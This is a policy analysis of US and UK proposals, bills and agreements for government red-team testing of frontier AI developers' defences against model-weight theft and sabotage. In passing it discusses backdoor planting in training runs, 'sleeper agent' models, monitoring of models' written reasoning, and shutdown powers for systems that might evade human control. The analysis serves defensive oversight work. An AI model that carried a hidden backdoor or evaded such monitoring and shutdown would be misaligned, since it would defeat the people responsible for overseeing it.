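Besides RAND's designs, three published proposals would have government teams or their contractors attack a frontier developer's defences. None of the three cites a law that would give the testers access if the company refused. Most other proposals would have intelligence agencies help developers without testing their security, which is also what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2025.

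### What the companies asked for

Both companies sent recommendations to the White House in March 2025, while it was preparing the AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) made eight recommendations on the security of frontier developers. They included channels for sharing threat information with intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and NIST standards for the sites that train and run AI models. The company also wanted federal purchasing rules to reward better security, and a government study of what extra protection highly autonomous models might need. None of the eight involved an agency testing a developer's defences.

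Anthropic was more willing to accept compulsory tests of its models, arguing that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. The distinction is understandable because a capability evaluation exposes much less of a company's business than an attack on its network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation that includes outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

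OpenAI (2025) proposed a single "front door" to the government in the Commerce Department, which would work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would share classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage, and protect the information companies gave them. Participating companies would in return get an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. OpenAI's example of such a law was California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have required developers to protect their models and hire outside auditors. OpenAI's proposal had no binding federal equivalent, so a developer could have avoided a state's security rules without accepting any federal ones.

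OpenAI accepted a security test as a condition of selling to the government. It complained that FedRAMP approval took 12 to 18 months and suggested a faster route for companies that met criteria such as a recent outside penetration test "with all findings addressed". A company with unrepaired flaws would not qualify for the faster route, a clearer consequence than most of the researchers' proposals attach to a failed test.

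OpenAI also wanted faster facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work and can take a year or longer to get. The government reviews security at cleared sites, so this is probably the closest either company came to inviting an inspection. The review would cover only the classified work, not the rest of the research network.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* later noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. Like both submissions, the plan did not propose testing developers' networks.

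### Help without obligation

The Cipher Brief article on unreleased models compares its proposed voluntary guidelines to the federal biosafety guidance that laboratories follow. It also recommends that the president designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, with a lead agency that offers developers tailored security services. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the non-profit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a similar proposal and adds that the Department of Homeland Security should lead and that NIST should write standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5.

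Both proposals use an Energy Department programme called CRISP as a model. Under CRISP, electricity companies put sensors on their networks, and government analysts check the traffic for signs of known attackers. A version for AI developers could give warnings all year round, unlike an occasional test. But the traffic might include customers' conversations with AI models, so developers would need to place the sensors carefully or filter the data first.

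In *After Mythos*, another IAPS publication, Rosen and Covino recommended that the NSA's AI Security Center offer "voluntary threat detection and analysis" to frontier developers and to the data centres that hold their weights. They wrote before the June 2026 directives, and NSPM-11 soon gave the center a similar job. Including data centres is useful because the NSA needs a cloud company's consent to test its systems. If the developer and the cloud company were both already partners of the center, a joint test would be easier to arrange.

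The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes the most active kind of help. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, it recommends that the FBI, NSA and CIA help developers catch spies. The agencies would work with companies on monitoring software, restricting what each employee can see, physical surveillance, and operations to mislead foreign intelligence services. The White House would order this in a classified memorandum.

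This would address the insider threat, which network tests easily miss. It would also raise legal problems that IFP does not discuss. A company can monitor its own offices and work accounts, but if federal agents helped it watch particular employees, the monitoring would start to resemble an investigation.

The best argument for voluntary help is that it can begin immediately. Developers may also be more open about their weaknesses with an agency that has no power to punish them. However, Nevo gives two reasons why companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. First, a company bears only part of the damage from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Free advice reduces the cost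 of security but does not solve either problem.

### Tests by intelligence agencies

Nevo's own proposal includes the toughest test. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead "live-fire" attacks on strategically important AI systems. The testers would exploit secret software flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and test what someone with an insider's login could do. Developers would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

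Nevo does not identify the legal authority for these tests or for the repair orders. The CIA's role would be especially hard to justify, because the National Security Act denies the agency internal security functions. The schedule is also demanding. If each test lasted three months, like CISA's exercise at the infrastructure organisation, every developer would have a government team in its network all year. Testing five developers would take 60 team-months a year, or six teams each working for ten months.

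*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) focuses on tampering. To plant a backdoor in a model, an attacker usually has to get into the developer's systems and then corrupt the training process. Few teams are good at both, so Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development tools. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Trail of Bits would start with that access and try to corrupt a model.

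The specialists would attack a copy of the training system, because damage to a real training run could cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the test less realistic. The attackers would have full access and know all the defences in the early rounds, then lose these advantages one by one. This would show how strong the defences must be before the developer's staff can detect and block an attack.

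Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 military exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools. It exposed serious weaknesses and led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. But the Pentagon needed no outside permission to attack its own networks, so the exercise is a better precedent for the method than for the legal basis.

Banerjee and Aarne would begin by testing one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the tests could become mandatory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. The contract requirement could work because developers would consent to testing when they signed. The infrastructure requirement would need a new law, since designation gives no agency the power to test. A programme that started in January 2027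 would not become mandatory until 2029.

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* gives the most detail on staffing and funding. The Defense and Commerce Departments would create an AI Security Office with a $250 million pilot programme and about 200 full-time staff. A red team would try to gain access to developers' systems and model weights, while a separate team advised the companies on network, physical and personnel security. The main exercise would take place within 150 days.

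Contractors would do about 80 percent of the work. The office would quickly commit $185 million of the budget by signing 14 contracts worth $10 million each for attack and defence teams, and three worth $15 million each for secure computing sites. Candidates for the attack teams include the NSA's AI Security Center, the security firm CrowdStrike and Microsoft's threat intelligence team. Developers would probably object to Microsoft, which builds AI models itself. Developers would know the date of the exercise in advance, so it would not measure how well they detect an unexpected intruder.

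Miyazono would create the office through an agreement between the two departments. An agreement is enough to organise cooperation, but Miyazono also expects the Senate to confirm the director, and a post that requires Senate confirmation must be established by law. The departments would also need authority from Congress to pool their money in a shared account. A pilot with willing companies could avoid both requirements if the departments used existing staff and separate budgets.

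| Proposal | The agencies' part | Legal basis | Staff and money | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA attack AI systems every quarter | None given for the tests | No figure for the tests | Must repair critical flaws quickly; no penalty given |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Intelligence agencies attack networks; private firms attack models | Consent at first, then contracts or infrastructure designation | No figure for testers | No penalty given |
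| Miyazono | A new office hires red teams, possibly including the NSA | Agreement between two departments | About 200 staff and $250 million | No penalty given |
| Rosen and Covino | NSA detects and analyses threats | Consent | No figure for the NSA's work | No pass or fail |
| IFP | FBI, NSA and CIA improve counterintelligence | Presidential memorandum and cooperation from companies | No figure for this work | No pass or fail |
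| The Cipher Brief | CISA, NSA and FBI write guidelines; a lead agency provides services | Consent, after infrastructure designation | No figure | No pass or fail |

Banerjee and Aarne's plan is the easiest of the three testing proposals to start. NSPM-11 already directs the NSA and other agencies to offer willing companies joint red-team exercises, so a pilot with one or two developers would need no new law. Officials would still have to find testers and decide what a developer must do if it fails.

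*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter approach. Companies would have to tell the government how they protect their training systems and model weights, and the requirements could become stricter as models improved. The paper also calls for the government to halt training runs that break its rules. Its example of a violation is failing to notify officials beforehand, so it is unclear whether poor security alone would justify halting a run.

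### Access to contracts, land and power

Governments have good reason to check the products they buy, and they can require tests in contracts without creating a regulator. Procurement therefore appeals even to people who disagree about regulation. Anthropic wanted purchasing rules to reward security, and OpenAI was willing to show the results of a penetration test. However, a developer can avoid these requirements by choosing not to sell to the government.

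Frontier developers all need electricity and land, which could give officials more influence over them. IFP proposes special industrial zones, in communities that agree to host them, where data centres would get permits faster. Federal agencies would assess each proposed zone's security and energy supply. Developers would have to pay for grid upgrades and negotiate benefits for local residents.

IFP does not include a test of the developer's network in this bargain, but Congress could add one. Testing would have to continue after construction, since the government would lose most of its influence once the data centre was running. It would also need to cover both the AI developer and the data centre's owner, which are often different companies. Otherwise, a well-guarded data centre could be running models that spies had already copied from the developer's offices.

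### Secure facilities that the government owns

Nevo also proposes that the government build data centres secured to SL5. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. It would start with small prototypes that only run finished models. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be critical to national security. Nevo expects the full-size sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

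IFP supports a similar prototype at SL4 or SL5. It cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version.

Government ownership would remove much of the legal difficulty of testing. If an agency used the site for classified or military work, the NSA could examine its defences under existing powers and certify them. Testers would not have to negotiate access to a developer's whole network, and the government could require security measures that no company would adopt alone.

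But moving a model to a government site does not protect the copies that the developer keeps for research, and a prototype that cannot train models would not protect the weights during development. The prototype would also be a very attractive target if it held several companies' best models. IFP suggests that companies could transfer their weights "if the situation demands it", but does not explain who would decide or whether a company could refuse. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how officials could use its models, developers would want those questions settled before they transferred any weights.

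*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project that brings together AI developers, data centre operators and national security experts. It aims to enable a developer to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) within three to six months of deciding to do so. The project's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts the government's construction rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets so that private facilities could follow them. It includes a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold model weights.

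Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve the building, whereas an official approves a government secret facility. Approval by the company would be quick, and the approver would know the site well, but might be under pressure to open it on time. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of employees is good enough for SL5, or whether companies would need classified contracts or a new law to get the government's help. An agency could also approve the buildings under such contracts or such a law.

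### Civilian and private assessors

In a Federation of American Scientists paper on Executive Order 14409, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared agencies still make the final decision.

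Liu's objection is about capability evaluations, but it also applies to security assessments. An agency that wrote the standard, attacked the network and judged the repairs would have little reason to admit that its standard was poor. Research centres could check the agency's work, but because they hold defence contracts, they would be less independent of the NSA's parent department than of AI developers.

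Other writers prefer a civilian agency. A Lawfare article on an earlier White House plan to review AI models questioned what legal authority could make companies take part, and noted that existing law already allowed voluntary testing through CAISI. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with the NSA advising on company security. A civilian lead might reassure customers who would not want an intelligence agency to have access to their data, but CAISI would still have to borrow people who can break into networks.

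Rosen and Covino propose that the government accredit private auditors of frontier developers, as part of a plan for testing models before release. Regulators or federal buyers could require accredited auditors, or accreditation could just show which auditors are good. The government could extend the scheme to security audits. Private firms can pay more than agencies and expand faster, so using private auditors may be the only way to check many developers often.

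However, the auditors would need agreed methods, and *AI Security Priorities* lists protocols for auditing AI companies among the work researchers still have to do. The NSA could help by writing an attack plan from its classified reports and giving it to auditors with security clearances.

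## Bills in the US Congress

Congress has legislated twice on the theft of AI models, both times in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. One provision directs the NSA to write voluntary guidance for developers, and the other directs the Pentagon to put security requirements into its AI contracts. Neither authorises a government team to attack a developer's network. By early December 2026, lawmakers had proposed three stronger measures on frontier AI, but these focus on testing models.

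### The AI Security Playbook

In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have the NSA's AI Security Center write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers. The NSA director would decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to cover, such as those that match human experts in hacking or biology. The bill's definition of theft includes copying through "public interfaces", so the playbook could address distillation as well as break-ins.

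The NSA would look for weaknesses specific to AI in data centres and at developers. It would identify what would be most useful to a thief, including models and the "core insights" behind training them, and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks.

The bill is more ambitious about the government's own role. The NSA would have to identify any levels of security that would need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. It would also describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in "a highly secure governmental environment", similar to the government data centres that Nevo proposes. The bill requires this description to cover guarding model weights, vetting staff, controlling access, catching spies and planning for emergencies, but gives the NSA more freedom over what to advise companies.

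Intelligence assessments and detailed methods could go into a classified annex, while general advice for companies would be unclassified. The NSA would report its progress to the intelligence committees within 90 days and deliver a final report, with a public version, within 270 days.

The bill would not bind developers. It directs the NSA to write a document, and under a separate clause, the passage on government involvement cannot be read as authorizing regulation or enforcement. NSA staff would visit sites where companies develop AI, but they would have no right to enter. The stated purpose of the visits is to anticipate what advanced systems will be able to do, which is closer to evaluating capabilities than to checking a company's defences.

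Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, S. 3202, in November 2025, as FedScoop reported. It drops the hypothetical government project and moves most of the same protections into the advice for industry. It also covers sabotage and requires classified material for security briefings. This version would probably give a developer's security team more practical help.

### The version that became law

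Lawmakers included the playbook as Section 411 of H.R. 5167, the House intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026. Congress then passed a much thinner provision, Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

| | House bill (H.R. 3919) | Senate bill (S. 3202) | Enacted law (Section 6601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
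| Weights, insiders and access control | Listed for a hypothetical government project | Listed as subjects for the guidance | Not listed |
| Study of a secure government project | Yes | No | No |
| Visits to developers | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned; companies may collaborate voluntarily |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | The NSA director decides |

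Section 6601 adds "security guidance" to the duties of the AI Security Center, which Congress had written into law a year earlier, according to Lawfare. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of its supply chain and development that would most help a foreign state, and strategies for dealing with attacks. It may work with willing companies and researchers and provide them with computing resources.

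The law sets no delivery date. Under the House bill's timetable, which was dropped, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. The NSA director must publish the guidance but can do so at a classified level and choose who receives it, so a developer without cleared staff might never see the most useful parts. The NSA's March 2026 guidance on the AI supply chain already overlaps with one of the required subjects, and Section 6601 would not stop the agency from treating a series of such documents as compliance.

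### Security requirements for Pentagon contractors

Section 1513 of the same act has more force. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI that the department acquires, and then write it into the department's purchasing rules. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI under an agreement with the department would have to follow the framework.

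The framework must cover insider threats, corrupted training data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportional to the risk that stealing or altering the system would pose to national security. For the most capable AI, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

Congress also defined the protected technology broadly, to include model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods a company used to build the system. Section 1513 might therefore extend contractual protection to copies on a developer's ordinary servers, which are outside the NSA's authority. A cloud company that hosts the model under its own agreement with the Pentagon would also have duties.

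However, the provision has large gaps. It does not cover models that developers keep for their own research, because the Pentagon has not acquired them. A developer might also argue that the Pentagon has not "acquired" a model it only uses over the internet. The secretary must weigh security against any slowdown in AI development, and contractors could use this requirement to argue for lighter rules.

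Private assessors are likely to do much of the checking. Congress wants the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its programme for assessing defence contractors. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the department finalised that programme in autumn 2025 and expects it to cover the whole defence industrial base. Such an audit would not show whether the controls could stop a foreign intelligence service. Section 1513 requires protection similar to that of a national security system, but does not give the NSA the power to examine the protected systems that it usually has over national security systems. The Pentagon could address this by requiring a government red-team test in the framework's top tier.

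The act required the secretary to update Congress on the work within 180 days (by mid-June 2026) but set no deadline for finishing the framework. Section 1512 separately covered the Pentagon's own AI security policy and called for a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026.

An earlier draft of the defence act had a section on a public-private cybersecurity partnership to protect highly capable AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1513 provides for collaboration with industry only in developing the framework. The White House offered companies a broader partnership six months later, in NSPM-11.

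### The 2027 intelligence and defence bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, has eleven sections on AI, but none revives the playbook. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence on foreign attempts to exploit American AI systems, including attempts to steal intellectual property. Officials would prepare versions of this intelligence that companies could use without exposing secret sources.

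The committee tried to keep the programme separate from regulation and politics. Taking part would not count as government certification, and the programme could not set standards for AI development. Officials could not exclude a company for its political or ideological views, which would matter to a developer in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

Officials could, however, choose participants based partly on how mature their cybersecurity is. This makes sense when officials are sharing secrets, but it could exclude the companies that most need help. Under the bill, information that companies provide would also be protected from disclosure to the public, but not to regulators.

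Section 704 would give the AI Security Center a subsidised "test-bed" where outside researchers could examine models before release, with the vendor's consent. The NSA would use the results to advise vendors on threats to their models and on how foreign states might misuse them. The research could reveal ways to manipulate a model, but it would not test the network that holds the weights. The provision needs updating because it directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

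Two other sections are relevant to future assessments. One deals with AI vulnerabilities in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own operations. A developer would want the rules for AI flaws settled before it let the NSA look for them in its systems. The other section would deny the Director of National Intelligence police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, so the Super Intelligence Force could not rely on its chairman, the current director, to compel a developer to accept a test.

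The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July, with AI and counterintelligence among its priorities, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Celeste Vance, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

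### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The three main proposals on frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
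| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Limits on how fast AI capabilities grow |

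Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have set duties, including independent audits and incident reports, that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision.

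The SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to RAND's SAFE-AI design, would give evaluators the closest access. Government staff would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The tests would cover unreleased systems such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Hashim and colleagues describe no test of developers' defences against theft in any of the three proposals, and no role for the NSA or CISA. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes neither. An on-site evaluator might notice poor security, such as too many employees with access to weights, but would not replace a red team.

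The consequences of failure under the SAFE AI Act are also better suited to dangerous models than to weak security. The bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but stopping a model would not secure its weights or recover a stolen copy. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. That rule would probably not cover a foreign army's deliberate use of a stolen model, so the threat of lawsuits would do little to make companies guard their weights.

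These proposals could still support a security assessment if Congress added one. The new regulator could set a required level of protection for model weights, ask the NSA or CISA to test developers' security, and withhold approval until developers fixed serious flaws. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would be the simplest place to add this condition, though the condition would have to apply before training to protect a model from the start.

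The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft listed by the Congressional Research Service, also includes security testing of frontier models. S. 5061, the bill on NSA access, likewise concerns only models.

### Evaluators inside companies

Some politicians and at least one developer support putting evaluators inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called "truly independent monitors" one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them. This was in September, before he introduced the MONITOR Act.

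*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a precedent from defence contracting, where the Pentagon places staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency in weapons factories to oversee work as it happens. The framework would put examiners inside AI companies. Defence and intelligence agencies would join NIST and others in setting hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The hazards it names are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of these clearly covers theft, but intelligence agencies could use their part in setting safeguards to add protection against it.

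Anthropic first circulated a weaker plan. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft relied on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Poorly secured model weights would rarely meet that test, because officials would have to foresee both a theft and how the thief would use the weights.

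Anthropic promised to revise its leaked draft bill after safety advocates objected that it would make dangerous models harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the company's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, which could give the government time for a short security check but not a full red-team exercise.

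In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic's October draft gives this objection some support, because it would have made it harder for the government to block the company's own models. The objection has less force against tests by government red teams, because a developer cannot choose or pay those testers. But expensive security rules could favour rich companies over smaller competitors. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the strictest requirements to developers whose models a foreign state would most want to steal.

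### Prospects from January 2027

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan, Schiff and Beyer get hearings and votes. Their bills will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act has the clearest claim to bipartisan support, although Maloy is its only Republican backer. Its sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, evaluators might not arrive until December 2028. However, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

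None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards so that rules would not vary by state. Some Republicans may insist on that approach again, and Democrats would then have to decide how much state authority to give up for a federal law.

The administration may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. This overlap could make it easier for Congress and the administration to agree, but officials who already get cooperation informally may see little reason to accept a law that limits their discretion.

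Standalone AI bills have struggled to reach a floor vote. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The annual defence act has a better record, and both the NSA guidance and the contractor rules became law through it. An amendment to the next act could require a government red-team test for the top tier of Pentagon AI contractors. This would not cover developers that do no business with the Pentagon, but the committees that write the act already oversee many of the people who could run the test.

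## The United Kingdom: the NCSC and the AI Security Institute

Britain's two main bodies in this field, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), cannot make a frontier developer accept a security assessment. The NCSC can only offer help, and AISI evaluates only models that developers agree to share. A cyber security bill in its final stages in Parliament would give regulators power over large data centres and perhaps over some AI companies. The most useful British precedent for testing developers' security is CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for using simulated attacks to test banks' defences.

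### What each body may do today

Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, can advise and assist the government on protecting information and, where it sees fit, do the same for other organisations in Britain or abroad. The NCSC can therefore help a developer that has no defence contract, even one based in California. It also helps victims of serious attacks recover.

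The NCSC is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order it to fix security flaws. It approves private firms, through a scheme called CHECK, to carry out penetration tests of government and other important systems. A developer could hire one of these firms without asking the government. The developer would get a report on its own weaknesses but no certificate from the NCSC, which approves only the tester.

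Any such test needs the consent of whoever controls the machines, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. GCHQ can get warrants to hack computers for intelligence purposes, but such a warrant would be a strange basis for a programme meant to help the owner.

AISI has no statutory powers. The minister for AI told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists, who were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and testing safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In AISI's work, "safeguards" usually means measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, not protection against theft.

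The minister also said that Britain had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. The word "retain" suggests that ministers did not assume this access would continue.

Both bodies are helping to plan the government's response to serious incidents caused by AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments usually handle. The plans might eventually require closer contact with developers' security teams, but the October announcement did not mention testing them.

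### Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The government has signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. Anthropic's, from February 2025, came with a promise to keep working with AISI on evaluating models' capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), provides for exchanging information on the same two subjects.

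Google DeepMind's memorandum, signed in December 2025, refers to a shared commitment to "secure, responsible AI development". A separate research agreement gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company shared access to data and ideas. The first research topics have little to do with protecting model weights. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, they were monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering, and AI's effects on the economy.

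These agreements are weak. A DSIT press release (2025) describes the DeepMind memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding", and the OpenAI memorandum has the same status. Either side could withdraw, but the two sides could also add a security test without waiting for Parliament to legislate.

The announced terms and the October statement contain no sign that AISI or the NCSC has tested a developer's network, staff or buildings. The NCSC may have done so privately, since neither it nor the developer would have much reason to publicise the results.

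### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The Bill extends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover essential services such as energy, water and health, to data centres. As introduced, it covered those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A site large enough to train a frontier model would easily qualify.

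Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centres, and the Information Commissioner would oversee cloud and other digital services. Under the 2018 regulations, a regulator can inspect a company or make it hire an approved inspector at its own expense. Inspectors may enter business premises and carry out tests. As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

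This is already close to a mandatory security assessment, but it covers the data centre rather than the AI developer. An operator that rents out space controls the doors, power and cooling, while its tenant controls the servers that hold the model weights. Ofcom could therefore find the building secure without detecting a stolen password in the tenant's research team.

Companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Business Quarter notes that the duty would extend to attacks that compromise security without interrupting a service, so it could cover the theft of model weights. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, proposed narrowing the definition of a data centre incident by removing events that "could have had" a significant impact. This would reduce operators' paperwork but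 might also let them leave a failed theft unreported.

It is less clear whether the Bill covers AI developers. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) is meant to protect systems that support "essential activities", and stealing a model does not stop it working for its customers. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that peers complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill.

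On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, which said the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and punish them if they refused. The clause could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

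Both descriptions could be accurate, because a broad clause can leave most of the detail to later regulations. If the clause becomes law in that form, ministers might be able to require a test of a developer's defences, but they would have to justify it as protection for essential services. That would be easy for a test of defences against sabotage of a model used by a hospital, but harder to justify if the concern were theft of an unreleased model that no hospital uses.

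The October announcement did not include a separate bill on frontier AI. The government promised only to "legislate wherever necessary".

### Proposals from the House of Lords

Most of the detailed plans from research institutes for testing developers' defences are written for the US government. The main British proposals come from members of the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes dozens of amendments to the Bill that they had tabled by 21 August. Peers often table amendments at this stage to make a minister explain the government's position, so a tabled amendment is not necessarily likely to pass.

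| Proposal | Legal basis | Who would do the work | Would it test a developer's defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI approval of AI services before UK release (Baroness Kidron) | New duty on AI services that the Bill covers | AISI, with no extra staff specified | No, it would test models |
| Yearly independent security audits (Lord Birt) | New law and a new regulator | Independent auditors | Yes, if the developer were a regulated company |
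| Emergency shutdown of data centres and AI systems (Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron) | Regulations under the Bill | Ministers, with equipment that companies must install | No |
| Government amendment on AI | The Bill, then detailed regulations | Left to the regulations | Possibly |

All four would be mandatory. Kidron's would give AISI by far the largest new job. AISI would have to establish that a model could not, for example, evade human control or help terrorists attack infrastructure. That would be hard to prove, and AISI would need many more staff. Another Kidron amendment would let AISI or the Information Commission bring a small digital company under the rules if it posed a risk out of proportion to its size. This would be useful for regulating a young AI company with few employees and a very capable model.

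The shutdown power attracted the most press coverage, including Kelly's (2026) *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The power would do nothing about stolen weights, but companies would have to hold regular emergency exercises.

Lord Birt's audits come closest to a security assessment. An Office for Cyber Resilience would decide which companies needed an audit. Each company would share its results only with its own board, except for serious weaknesses and breaches, which it would report to the Office in confidence. This confidentiality might reassure a developer worried about its secrets. But the Office could also impose fines, so a company would have some reason to prefer an auditor who found little.

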